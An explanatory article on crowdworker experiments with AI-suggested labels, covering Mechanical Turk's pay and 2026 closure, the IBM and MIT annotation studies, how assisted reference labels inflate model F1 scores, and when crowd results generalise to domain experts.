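# Crowdworkers as Test Subjects in Studies of AI-Assisted Annotation

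## What is AI-assisted annotation, and who worked on Mechanical Turk?

Annotation, or labelling, means attaching labels to data so that the data can train or test a machine-learning model. An annotator might mark the topic of a message or the outline of a tumour in a scan. In AI-assisted annotation, software proposes a label and a person makes the final choice. Researchers have run many experiments with crowdworkers to test whether this help makes people faster or more accurate. Crowdworkers do small paid tasks through an online platform, which for years was often Amazon Mechanical Turk. Those in these experiments had no special knowledge of the material. AI companies now also pay doctors, lawyers and engineers to produce and judge training data, and results from crowdworkers may not hold for them.

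### One message, three ways to label it

*Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling Through an AI Assisted Interface* (Desmond et al., 2021) describes an IBM experiment in which annotators had to give each message from a telephone company's customers one of 21 labels. For example, the correct label for "Why does my call drop every time I drive to work?" is "Network Complaints".

Without assistance, the annotator sees the message next to all 21 labels in alphabetical order. They work out what the customer wants and go down the list until a label fits. They can go wrong by misreading the message, misunderstanding what a label covers, or stopping at the first label that looks close enough.

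Label recommendations shorten the annotator's search for the right label. Desmond and colleagues used a semi-supervised algorithm, which learns from a few labelled messages and many unlabelled ones, to estimate which labels were most probable. The annotator saw a list of the top five and still had to choose, because at most one was correct.

In pre-annotation, the software fills in a single label, and the annotator accepts, changes or deletes it. For the dropped call, "Network Complaints" would already be in place and the annotator would only have to confirm it. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course for survey researchers, gives an example with figures instead of topics. A table lists a company's 2020 emissions in one category as 533. Below it, the annotator reads that the figure is 523 according to the AI, and has to say whether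 this is correct. The annotator can catch the error by checking the table, but can also accept it with one click without looking. A list of five labels offers no such default, so a finding about one kind of assistance may not apply to the other.

To score the answers, researchers need reference labels, which they treat as correct. Many papers call these the "gold standard" or "ground truth". In the IBM experiment, experts made the reference labels, so an annotator who chose anything except "Network Complaints" was counted as wrong. Some studies instead check how often annotators agree with each other. This is a weaker test when everyone has seen the same suggestions, because annotators who accept the same mistake still agree. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bias in the Loop* that agreement may then overestimate quality.

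Suppose the 21 labels include one for faulty handsets, and the software wrongly fills it in for the dropped call. An annotator who leaves it there has undercorrected, meaning they accepted a wrong suggestion. If the software fills in "Network Complaints" and the annotator changes it to the handset label, they have overcorrected, meaning they rejected a right one. Beck and colleagues measure the two errors separately. This is useful because an annotator who trusts the software too much can have the same overall accuracy as one who trusts it too little.

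Over-reliance means following suggestions without checking them enough, so that wrong ones get through. A single undercorrection doesn't prove over-reliance, because the annotator may have thought hard about the dropped call and still settled on the handset. Someone who accepts every label unread can still get a perfect score if the software makes no mistakes, so an experiment can detect over-reliance only if some of the suggestions are wrong.

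Anchoring is the pull of a first suggestion on a person's own judgement, and it can affect even people who check the suggestion. An annotator who sees the handset label may start thinking about the phone's battery and never consider gaps in coverage along the road. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) describes anchoring as a change in the decision process, with people who see a suggestion tending to accept it.

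### How Mechanical Turk worked

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005. According to TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* (2026), the company first built it to label product data on its own retail site. The name refers to an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" with a human chess master hidden inside.

Customers, whom Amazon called requesters, posted small self-contained jobs known as Human Intelligence Tasks, or HITs, and set a price for each. Labelling the dropped-call message could be one HIT. A worker picked a task from a list, completed it in a browser and submitted the answer. According to Amazon's *FAQs* for workers, the requester then had 30 days to approve or reject the answer, and Amazon took no part in the decision. Workers were not paid for rejected answers.

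Rejections also lowered a worker's approval rate, the share of their submitted tasks that requesters had approved, which requesters used to filter workers. The 2023 paper *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* lists thresholds from the research literature that range from a 90% approval rate with 100 approved tasks to 99% with about 2,500. Workers thought 99% was unreasonable because requesters often rejected work without giving a reason. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026), Kauffman, who relied on the platform as a full-time job and later organised its workers, recalls mass rejections of finished work. Better-paying requesters also often wanted people with a long record, which new workers lacked. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) estimates that building that record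 takes roughly 2.25 months of full-time work on poorly paid tasks.

The "Masters" qualification was a tier above the ordinary filters. Amazon awarded it automatically, using statistical models based on workers' approval rates, time on the platform and variety of work. Workers could not apply for it. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* reports that Amazon had stopped granting it by 2019. Amazon's help pages still described the qualification until the platform's last months. Requesters who required Masters workers paid Amazon an extra 5% of the reward.

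Desmond and colleagues recruited Mechanical Turk workers with the Masters title for the IBM experiment. The title certified a good record on many kinds of small tasks, but not knowledge of telephone networks or any other subject. A requester who wanted subject knowledge could write a test for it or pay for "Premium Qualifications", which sorted workers by characteristics such as age or job function, using their answers to profile questionnaires.

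Pay on Mechanical Turk was low. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017) collected logs of 3.8 million tasks from 2,676 workers who had installed a browser plug-in between 2014 and early 2017. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. The average requester paid over $11 an hour, but requesters who paid less posted far more tasks. Workers also spent unpaid time searching for tasks, doing work that requesters rejected, and starting tasks that they never submitted. The plug-in's users had volunteered, so they may not represent all workers, but these logs are better evidence than workers' recollections.

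These conditions matter for experiments with AI suggestions. Workers on piece rates lose money with every minute they spend checking, and those who fear having their work rejected may hesitate to overrule a label proposed by the requester's own software. Both pressures give workers a reason to accept suggestions too readily, and salaried specialists don't face either in the same form.

Researchers used Mechanical Turk because it was fast and cheap and gave them access to many workers. Amazon advertised a global workforce available 24 hours a day, and more than 500,000 people had signed up, although far fewer would have been working on any one day. Having three workers label each of 1,000 messages at five cents a label would cost a researcher $180, made up of $150 for the workers and the 20% fee listed in Amazon's *Pricing*. Computer scientists used the platform to build large datasets. According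 to *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, thousands of Mechanical Turk workers built ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled images that became central to computer vision research. Psychologists used the platform too. A 2011 paper by Buhrmester, Kwang and Gosling on the quality of its data had been cited more than 2,300 times by the time the Association for Psychological Science published *Under the Hood of Mechanical Turk*, about a decade after the platform's launch.

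Sample size matters especially in experiments on assistance, because the effects can be small and every extra condition divides the sample. Beck and colleagues had eight conditions and calculated that they needed at least 2,750 annotators, more than most researchers could recruit if the task required radiologists. They recruited theirs on Prolific, a competitor of Mechanical Turk.

### The closure, and where the work went

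Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026 and told existing users in a banner on its help pages that the change would not affect them. Within a month it announced that the platform would close. Kauffman reports that many workers heard the news from one another before Amazon's email arrived on 27 August. The company gave no reason beyond a regular assessment of its services. TechSpot's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after more than 20 years* (2026) points to competition from newer firms and also mentions workers' use of chatbots to complete tasks. The platform closed on 30 September, as Amazon's *FAQs* (2026) confirm.

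Accounts differ on what happened to two related Amazon services: SageMaker Ground Truth, which runs labelling projects, and Augmented AI, which sends a model's output to human reviewers. Amazon wrote that customers of both can no longer choose Mechanical Turk workers, though its statement that the closure "also applies to" the two services could suggest that both had shut. *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth* explains that Amazon's cloud division separately stopped selling Ground Truth to new customers on 30 July. Existing customers can still use it with their own staff or an outside vendor. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reports the same cut-off date for new customers of Augmented AI.

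Academic researchers could also recruit participants elsewhere. Prolific offers samples that match the population on characteristics such as age and sex. CloudResearch markets its *Connect* platform as a replacement for Mechanical Turk and promises to screen participants in every study, not only when they join. Both supply much the same kind of participant as Mechanical Turk, members of the public who do online tasks for money. Better screening may make their data cleaner, but it won't make them specialists.

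The commercial market has moved towards specialists. According to Eckman and colleagues, crowdworkers are fast, cheap and plentiful but vary in quality and training, while domain experts do high-quality work but are expensive and scarce. Mercor, founded in 2023 as a recruitment platform, now finds professionals to produce training data. It says about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week, according to the Chinese news site ifeng in *Their New Job Is Teaching AI to Replace Them* (2026). Many write model answers and detailed criteria for judging answers, which takes longer and is more open-ended than choosing one of 21 labels. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, PYMNTS reported in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), though this is a top rate, not an average. At that rate, a lawyer labelling four messages a minute would take twelve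 and a half hours to do the job that cost $180 on Mechanical Turk, at a cost of $5,000.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether crowdworkers label well, whether AI assistance helps them, and whether it would help other people equally are separate questions, and answering one doesn't answer the others. People who discuss this research often treat them as one question.

To measure how well crowdworkers label, a researcher gives them messages without assistance and counts how many of their labels match the reference labels. The assistance effect is the accuracy of crowdworkers who see suggestions minus the accuracy of those who don't. Poor labellers can gain a great deal from assistance, while good ones may gain nothing. To learn whether assistance would help domain experts equally, a researcher has to measure the same effect among experts and compare the two.

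A little arithmetic shows how far the answers can diverge. With pre-annotation, an annotator ends up with the right label either by keeping a right suggestion or by repairing a wrong one. So

accuracy = p(1 − o) + (1 − p)r

where p is the share of suggestions that are right, o is the share of right suggestions that the annotator rejects (overcorrection), and r is the share of wrong suggestions that they replace with the correct label.

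Suppose, hypothetically, that the software is right 80% of the time, and that crowdworkers reject 5% of its right suggestions and correct half of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 86%. If they would have scored 70% alone, assistance has raised their accuracy by 16 points. Experts who would have scored 92% alone also end up at 86% if they handle the same suggestions as the crowdworkers did, so assistance has lowered their accuracy by six points. If they instead reject only 2% of the right suggestions and correct 90% of the wrong ones, they reach about 96%, a gain of four points. Although the software is the same in each case, we can't tell from the crowdworkers' gain whether it would help or hurt experts.

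Whether findings from crowdworkers apply to experts depends on how experts treat AI suggestions, especially wrong ones. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of crowdworkers labelling deliberately ambiguous material, acknowledges that crowdworkers may be particularly susceptible to AI suggestions and that annotators with domain knowledge might behave differently. It leaves to later work whether experts are less prone to anchoring and confident enough to overrule the AI when they should.

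## What did experiments with crowdworkers find about AI-suggested labels?

In IBM's 2021 experiment, crowdworkers who saw AI suggestions labelled customer messages a little more accurately and a little faster than those who didn't. A larger 2025 experiment with more ambiguous material found no gain in speed, but the workers' labels moved a long way towards the model's. Neither experiment included domain experts.

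### IBM's experiment on customer messages

Desmond and colleagues divided 54 Mechanical Turk workers with the Masters title into groups of 19, 18 and 17. They used 21 messages for training and 79 for the test. One group worked without assistance, one had a weak AI assistant, and one had a stronger version. The assistant listed five labels, and workers could click "View More" if none of them seemed right.

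| | No assistance | Weak assistant | Strong assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's top choice was correct | – | 44% | 59% |
| Correct label was among the five | – | 86% | 94% |
| Workers' accuracy | 72% | 79% | 78% |
| Seconds per message | 9.36 | 8.81 | 9.07 |
| Workers chose the top label | – | 45% | 64% |
| Workers accepted the top label when it was wrong | – | 11% | 26% |

Both assistants seem to have helped. A typical worker got about 57 of the 79 messages right alone and about 62 with either assistant. The benefit was greatest when the short list included the correct label and the worker only had to recognise it. Both assistants were poor by current standards, and a project today would more likely take its suggestions from a large language model.

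The assistants saved little time. The weak assistant saved about half a second per message, or 6%, and the strong one about 3%. At these speeds, labelling 10,000 messages would take 26 hours without assistance, and the weak assistant would cut that by an hour and a half. Workers spent about nine seconds on each message, probably mostly reading it, and a list of labels doesn't shorten the reading.

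With groups this small, even the gain in accuracy is uncertain. The difference between the strong assistant and no assistance was not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain it. If individual scores within each group had a standard deviation of ten points, the margin of error on a difference between two groups of 18 people would be about seven points. A measured gain of six points would then be compatible with anything from a loss of one point to a gain of 13. The researchers would then have needed about 45 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true six-point gain.

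For the same reason, the one-point gap between the two assisted groups doesn't rule out that a better assistant is more useful than a worse one.

### Did the workers rely on the assistant too much?

Desmond and colleagues inferred that labellers do not over-rely on AI-suggested labels. Someone who always took the weak assistant's top choice would have scored 44%, but the workers who used it scored 79%, so they must have rejected many bad suggestions.

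The results on undercorrection are less reassuring. When the top label was wrong, workers accepted it 11% of the time with the weak assistant and 26% with the strong one. The strong assistant was wrong on about 32 of the 79 messages, compared with 44 for the weak one, but its users accepted more wrong labels in total, about eight each compared with five.

From the figures in the table we can work back to roughly what the workers did with each suggestion. In both groups they kept about nine in ten of the top labels that were right. When the top label was wrong, users of the weak assistant found the correct one about 72% of the time, and users of the strong assistant about 60%. Using the formula for accuracy with pre-annotation, and treating the top label as the suggestion, this gives

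weak assistant: 0.44 × 0.88 + 0.56 × 0.72 ≈ 0.79

strong assistant: 0.59 × 0.90 + 0.41 × 0.60 ≈ 0.78

The strong assistant gave its users a better start, but they corrected a smaller share of its mistakes, and the two effects cancelled out. If they had corrected 72% of the wrong labels, they would have reached about 83%. These are estimates from rounded averages, so the last digit is imprecise.

Crowdworkers may have corrected the strong assistant's mistakes less well because they relied on it too much, or because its mistakes were harder to spot. A better algorithm tends to get the easy messages right, so those it mislabels are more often ambiguous, and its wrong labels are more often close to the right ones. For example, a customer who writes "my phone keeps cutting out" might have a bad signal or a bad handset.

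Harder messages probably don't explain the whole rise in undercorrection. Suppose the strong assistant's 32 errors all fell on messages that the weak one also got wrong, and users of the weak assistant made all five of their undercorrections on those 32. Their undercorrection rate on those messages would still be only about 15%, compared with 26% for the strong assistant's users. The rest of the rise could come from wrong labels that were more convincing, from greater trust in an assistant that was usually right, or from chance.

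The two overall percentages aren't enough to separate these explanations, but the unassisted group's answers could help, because its members labelled the same messages. If they often chose the same wrong labels without seeing any suggestion, the messages were confusing, but if they rarely did, the assistant's suggestions led people to the wrong labels.

The experiment shows that these workers didn't follow the assistant blindly. It is much weaker evidence that they relied on it to the right degree. It also gives some reason to worry about more accurate assistants, because people who see fewer mistakes may look for them less.

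### Easy material and non-expert workers

Desmond and colleagues acknowledge two problems with their sample, that Mechanical Turk workers have a gender imbalance, for which they cite a 2018 study by Difallah and colleagues, and that their participants were not experts. They call for tests of AI assistance on material that requires expertise. Levy and colleagues published one such test, on clinical text, in the same year as the Desmond paper.

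The warning about gender concerns the platform as a whole. The paper describes the participants' labelling experience, language, education and familiarity with AI, but not their gender, so we can't tell whether these 54 people were an unbalanced group or whether men and women responded differently to the suggestions. Groups of 17 to 19 would have been too small to compare men and women anyway. Other characteristics may matter more, since Beck and colleagues found that attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than demographic factors did.

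The workers' lack of expertise is harder to separate from the choice of task. The researchers picked customer messages partly because people without specialist knowledge could understand them. This made sense for a study on Mechanical Turk, since workers can't judge suggested labels for material they don't understand. But it means the experiment is limited both by its use of non-experts and by its use of material where expertise hardly matters.

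Replacing only the people or only the material would not fix this. Network engineers have little advantage over anyone else in seeing that a customer is complaining about dropped calls, so they might well behave like the crowdworkers on these messages. Crowdworkers sorting engineers' fault reports into 21 technical categories might not recognise the right label even when they saw it. They would then have more reason to trust the assistant, and their rate of undercorrection with the weak assistant might no longer be low. An engineer could check each suggestion against their own knowledge.

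The result therefore applies to non-experts who understand the material. Such people do a lot of commercial labelling work, but the result does not cover the projects for which companies now hire doctors and lawyers.

### Labelling many messages with one action

Software can also group similar items so that annotators can label them all at once. In *AI-Assisted Human Labeling*, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021) tested this with 156 Mechanical Turk participants, comparing its speed and accuracy with those of labelling one record at a time. They also varied the quality of the grouping algorithm to see how it affected over-reliance, and looked at ways to reduce that over-reliance.

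Suppose the software puts ten customer messages on one screen because they look alike. The annotator reads the first few, sees that they are about dropped calls, and labels all ten "Network Complaints", making one decision instead of ten. If the eighth message is about a cracked screen, the annotator has mislabelled it, perhaps without reading it.

*PEANUT* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a tool for labelling sounds and objects in video, reports that the approach did make annotation faster. It also cites Ashktorab and colleagues for the concern that annotators may give a whole batch one label without examining each item, because the AI has treated the items as similar.

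The effect on accuracy depends on how well the software groups items and how carefully people check the groups. If nine in ten items belong together and the annotator never looks for the one that doesn't, accuracy can't rise above 90%, however well the annotator knows the subject. Even an expert would have to read the eighth message to notice the cracked screen, and batching saves time largely by letting people skip reading individual items.

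The gain in speed can be much larger than the half-second in the IBM experiment. With Zhang and colleagues' own tool, people label selected key frames of a video instead of every frame, because neighbouring frames are usually alike. The tool also guides them through each step and lets them play back the video to check the result. In a study, 20 participants with varied experience annotated almost three times as many frames with the tool as without it, and accuracy stayed high. However, they were not a crowdworker sample, and the similarity of neighbouring frames is a safer basis for labelling in batches than an algorithm's prediction that two messages mean the same thing.

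### Suggestions from a language model on ambiguous material

IBM's customer messages each had one correct label, but Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara of MIT chose material on which reasonable people disagree. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* used 200 excerpts from group conversations held in New York in 2022, in which residents talked about Covid-19, vaccination and the help they had received. Community workers had written a codebook for these conversations that defined 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Basing decisions on data". An excerpt could have several labels or none. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston.

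The researchers recruited annotators on Prolific who lived in the US or UK, spoke English as a first language, had attended at least some college and had an approval rate of at least 95%. They paid $12 an hour. Before the main experiment, 15 people labelled the same 19 New York excerpts, and their agreement was low to medium. The researchers expected this because the task depends so much on interpretation.

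In the main experiment, five people from each group labelled each excerpt. One group saw no suggestions. A second saw a list under the heading "Suggested tags", and a third saw the same list under "Suggested tags from AI". A fourth saw the suggested labels highlighted in the answer form, which comes closest to pre-annotation. The suggestions for these three groups came from a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. A fifth group saw suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Both models are now well behind the best available. Two more groups labelled the Boston excerpts, one with GPT-4's suggestions and one without.

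The preprint gives the number of annotators as 410, while the abstract in the conference proceedings gives 350. The design required 350 people, since seven groups with 200 excerpts and five annotators per excerpt need 7,000 annotations, and each person was assigned 20 excerpts. Some annotators completed fewer than 20 and the researchers reassigned some of the tasks, so the higher figure probably includes the extra people who took on those tasks. Both abstracts report the same findings.

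Annotators were slower on average with suggestions, although Schroeder and colleagues had predicted they would be faster. Annotators of the New York excerpts took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without assistance, 78 with GPT-4's suggestions as text, 66 with highlighted labels and 91 with Llama's suggestions. On the Boston excerpts, the average rose from 72 seconds to 84.

This comparison is flawed because the assisted groups also had to rate how helpful and accurate the suggestions were for each excerpt, which must have taken some of the extra time. The rating may explain the whole 12-second difference from the baseline for highlighted labels, but it seems unlikely to explain the 24-second difference for text suggestions. Reading the suggestions and comparing them with the excerpt also takes time. The experiment gives no sign of a time saving, but we can't conclude from it that the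 suggestions themselves slowed people down.

All the assisted groups answered the additional question, so that question can't explain the differences between them. Annotators were about 12 seconds faster with highlighting than with the list of text. They didn't have to find a highlighted label in the form, and they may also have thought less about it.

Annotators liked the suggestions, rating them 1.24 on average on a scale from 0 (unhelpful) to 2 (helpful). In the New York groups, those who had assistance also felt more confident and believed they understood the task and the community better. To check their actual understanding, the researchers mixed two test questions into each person's work. About 12% of answers were wrong, with no significant difference between the groups. But the researchers had chosen questions on which nearly everyone agreed in the trial round, so a person could pass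 them easily and still follow the model on every difficult excerpt.

### How far the labels moved

To measure the model's influence, Schroeder and colleagues first turned each set of five answers into a single crowd decision. A label counted if at least three of the five people had chosen it. They then calculated

overlap = number of suggested labels that the crowd also chose ÷ number of suggested labels

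for each excerpt and took the average. If GPT-4 suggested five labels and the crowd chose two of them, the overlap was 40%. For the unassisted group, which never saw the suggestions, this figure shows how often people and model agreed independently.

| Annotators who had to agree | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions | Llama's suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
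| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

The middle columns compare the crowd's labels with GPT-4's, and the ranges cover the different ways of showing GPT-4's suggestions. Telling people the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Highlighting had the clearest effect on unanimity, with all five annotators agreeing on 38% of the suggested labels.

Majority voting magnifies an influence that affects all annotators, so the rise from 40% to more than 80% does not mean that twice as many individuals agreed with the model. Suppose, for simplicity, that all annotators have the same probability of choosing any suggested label. If that probability is 45%, a majority of five annotators will choose the label about 41% of the time. If it is 70%, the majority will choose it about 84% of the time. A 25-point shift in individual decisions is enough to produce a change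 about as large as the one in the experiment.

Projects often have several people label each item because a majority vote removes many of their mistakes when those mistakes are unrelated. If all the annotators have seen the same wrong suggestion, their mistakes are no longer unrelated. Even a moderate tendency to follow the suggestion can then make the majority label almost certain to be wrong.

Suggestions also changed what a researcher would learn from the conversations. In the unassisted group, the crowd applied "Basing decisions on data" to only four excerpts, making it the rarest of the three personal motives for health decisions. With GPT-4's suggestions shown as text, the crowd applied it to 19 excerpts, tying it for second with "Getting back to normal". A health department might decide to publish more statistics about vaccines after reading the assisted results, but would have little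 reason to do so after reading the unassisted ones.

The workers in the IBM experiment seem to have been more independent. But IBM's messages had correct answers, so an annotator could often see that a suggestion was wrong. In the New York conversations, the AI might suggest a label that the annotator wouldn't have thought of but couldn't rule out. The experiments also differed in the quality of the suggestions, the platform and the number of labels allowed, so we can't tell from them which of these differences mattered most.

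### Why assisted labels inflate a model's score

If annotators see a model's suggestions while they make reference labels, those labels are no longer an independent test of that model. Schroeder and colleagues used a common score called F1 to measure how much this can matter.

F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are also in the reference labels. Recall is the share of the reference labels that the model found. The formula is

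F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect score is 1. A model that applies a label to everything would have perfect recall but poor precision, and one that applies it only in the most obvious cases would have perfect precision but poor recall, so neither would get a high score.

In an invented example, unassisted annotators apply "Mistrust or Skepticism" to 10 excerpts. The model applies it to 15, including six of the annotators' 10. The model's precision is 6/15, or 0.40, its recall is 6/10, or 0.60, and its F1 is 0.48.

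A new group of annotators now sees the model's 15 suggestions before deciding. They accept 11 and add two excerpts of their own, so the reference labels cover 13 excerpts. Although the model's answers haven't changed, its precision rises to 11/15 (0.73), its recall to 11/13 (0.85), and its F1 to 0.79.

Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama scored higher when the reference labels came from people who had seen the model's suggestions. GPT-4's average F1 across 20 labels was 0.47 when measured against the unassisted crowd's labels and 0.79 when measured against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

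The averages hide large differences between labels. GPT-4's score for "Health Education & Support" rose from 0.20 to 0.76, while its score for "Discussion of post-pandemic future" stayed at 0.81. People and the model already agreed on the second label, so the suggestions could change little. The inflation tended to be largest for labels that people and the model had understood differently, where an unbiased test is most useful.

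Suppose a city wants to use GPT-4 to label thousands more conversations and requires an F1 of at least 0.75. It would reject GPT-4 if it measured F1 against independent reference labels, but accept it if it used assisted labels. In the second case, the city could also truthfully report that five people had reviewed every excerpt.

Assisted reference labels can also distort comparisons between models. GPT-4 and Llama scored almost the same on the unassisted labels. If a team built its reference labels with GPT-4's help and then tested both models on them, GPT-4 would probably have an unfair advantage, because some of its labels would now count as correct. A new model could lose points for reasonable labels that differed from GPT-4's.

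High agreement between annotators doesn't rule out the problem. The simplest protection is to have people label a separate test set before they see any model's output. Assistance can still be useful for labeling the much larger training set, although a model trained on those labels may learn the assistant's tendencies.

### Were the assisted labels worse?

The experiment shows that suggestions changed people's labels, but not that the new labels were worse. The unassisted annotators had to consider 20 labels for each excerpt, and some may have overlooked labels that clearly applied. If suggestions helped people notice those labels, the 0.47 is too low and part of the rise to 0.79 is a correction.

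There are also reasons to doubt that the models were right. When Schroeder and colleagues treated GPT-4's labels as the reference, Llama scored 0.62, well above either model's score against the unassisted crowd. The two models seem to have interpreted some labels similarly to each other but differently from people. For "Health Education & Support", the researchers suggest that GPT-4 may have applied a different concept from the annotators.

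One check would be to score each model against the labels people made with the other model's help. If both kinds of assistance had improved people's answers, GPT-4 should also score much higher on the Llama-assisted labels than on the unassisted ones. If its score rose mainly on labels made with its own suggestions, anchoring would be the more likely explanation.

Another possible baseline would be the judgment of people who know the material. The community workers who wrote the New York codebook had also labelled excerpts from the conversations, and they probably understood better than anyone what each label was supposed to capture. The experiment instead used the majority view of unassisted crowdworkers as its baseline. This was a fair way to measure the influence of suggestions, but it makes it hard to tell whether the crowd or the model was right when they disagreed.

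Schroeder and colleagues doubt that their result would hold for everyone. They suggest that domain experts might anchor less, and that people with ties to the community might accept or reject a model's interpretation differently. Someone who had worked in a New York vaccination clinic might overrule the model because they heard distrust of doctors in a remark that both the model and a Prolific worker took as a complaint about waiting times.

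Expertise may protect annotators less from a model's influence when several labels are defensible. Experts can reject a label that is plainly wrong, but may see no reason to reject a defensible one that differs from their own first choice. If so, experts would correct more of a model's factual errors than crowdworkers do, but would still shift towards the model's labels on ambiguous material.

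## When does a result from crowdworkers hold for other people?

A result from crowdworkers holds for other people if the assistance affects both groups in much the same way. The groups can differ in age, education or even skill, as long as those differences don't change how much the assistance helps. Survey experiments on Mechanical Turk have often met this condition. Experiments on AI-assisted annotation probably won't meet it when the other people are domain experts, because how much a suggestion helps someone depends on how well they would have done without it.

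External validity is the extent to which a study's result holds elsewhere. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, divide it into four dimensions: populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. In an annotation experiment, the population is the annotators, the treatment is the task and the help they get with it, the outcomes are the measures, and the context is the setting.

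IBM's gain of six or seven points could change if any of the four differed. Network engineers might gain less than Mechanical Turk workers did. The effect might also differ with a single pre-filled label instead of a list of five, or with fault reports instead of customer messages. Salaried staff can check more carefully than people on piece rates because they don't lose pay by taking longer. A company that mainly wants to catch the rare message about a dangerous fault also needs a measure other than average accuracy.

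If an experiment with engineers changed all of these at once and got a different result, nobody could tell which change caused it. It is easier to start by changing only the people.

### How the mix of people changes the average

Suppose a telephone company wants to know how much AI suggestions would help the team that labels its customers' messages. Some of the team have worked in a call centre and some haven't. The average effect on the team depends on how many people belong to each group and how much the suggestions help each one:

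average effect in a population = sum over groups of (share of the group) × (effect in the group)

In a hypothetical experiment, suggestions raise accuracy by eight points among people without call-centre experience and by two points among people with it. In the crowd sample, 90% of people have no such experience, so the average gain is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2, or 7.4 points. In the company's team, only 30% have no such experience, so the average gain would be 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2, or 3.8 points. The experiment's average is almost twice what the company would get, even though the experiment measured the gain in both groups correctly.

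With two groups, subtracting one average from the other gives

error = (share of a group in the sample − its share in the target population) × (effect in that group − effect in the other)

The error here is 0.6 × 6, or 3.6 points. There would be no error if the sample had the right mix of people or if the suggestions helped everyone equally, because either condition would make one of the factors zero.

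Accuracy without assistance doesn't appear in the formula. Former call-centre staff could be 20 points more accurate than everyone else on their own, and the crowd's result would still apply to them if suggestions added the same number of points for both groups. Coppock (2018), in *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*, makes this point about political attitudes. Mechanical Turk workers were more liberal than the American public, but that alone doesn't make an experiment misleading, because a message might shift liberals and conservatives by the same amount.

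### What reweighting can and can't repair

Researchers can often correct a skewed sample by reweighting it. They estimate the effect in each group, then average the estimates, weighting each by the group's share of the target population. In the example, weighting the eight-point effect by 30% and the two-point effect by 70% gives the correct 3.8 points.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. If the crowd sample has 200 people, only 20 of them have worked in a call centre, and in the study ten of those get assistance and ten don't. With a standard deviation of ten points between individuals, the margin of error on the effect in this group is about nine points, and reweighting gives the group 70% of the weight. The company's estimate for its own team would be a gain of 3.8 points, give or take about six.

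Reweighting also works only if the researchers measured the characteristic that matters. If they recorded age and sex but didn't ask about call-centre work, they can't separate the two groups. Coppock warns that reweighting can't help when the effect depends on something unmeasured that also influences who joins the sample.

Reweighting can't account for a group that is missing from the sample. Suppose nobody in the crowd sample has worked in a call centre, and let x be the effect on people who have. The average effect on the company's team is then 0.3 × 8 + 0.7x, or 2.4 + 0.7x, and the experiment contains no information about x.

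The company could still set limits. If its experienced staff score 90% without suggestions, they can't gain more than ten points. If the company also assumes that suggestions won't lower their score by more than ten points, the average effect for the team is between a loss of 4.6 points and a gain of 9.4. That range is too wide for the company to decide whether to buy the software. Recruiting another thousand crowdworkers would make the eight-point estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow the range for x. Working out how a conclusion changes with such assumptions is called sensitivity analysis, and statisticians are still developing it for this purpose, as in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026).

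Domain experts are usually missing from crowd samples in this way. Giving extra weight to crowdworkers with degrees doesn't make up for their absence, since a history graduate knows no more than anyone else about the technical categories in an engineer's fault report. Even a sample that includes a few doctors may not help much, because doctors who label messages for a few dollars an hour may not be typical of their profession.

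Researchers could instead plot the assistance effect against skill among crowdworkers and extend the line to experts. They would then have to assume that the line continues in the same direction, which the crowdworkers' data can't confirm.

### Why skill should change the effect

The earlier formula for accuracy with pre-annotation can serve as a small model of why experts and novices should differ. With a for the AI's accuracy, o for the rate of overcorrection and c for the chance that the annotator puts a wrong suggestion right, it reads

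assisted accuracy = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

In the following example all the numbers are invented. The AI is right 80% of the time, and a novice and an expert both reject 5% of its right suggestions. The novice puts 30% of the wrong ones right and the expert 60%:

novice: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.82

expert: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88

If the novice would have scored 60% alone and the expert 90%, assistance raises the novice's accuracy by 22 points and lowers the expert's by two, even though the expert corrects twice as many of the AI's mistakes.

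Measuring each person's unassisted accuracy separately on the items the AI gets right and the items it gets wrong shows where the gains and losses come from.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone, where the AI is right | 65% | 92% |
| Accuracy alone, where the AI is wrong | 40% | 82% |
| Accuracy alone, all items | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy with assistance, where the AI is right | 95% | 95% |
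| Accuracy with assistance, where the AI is wrong | 30% | 60% |
| Accuracy with assistance, all items | 82% | 88% |

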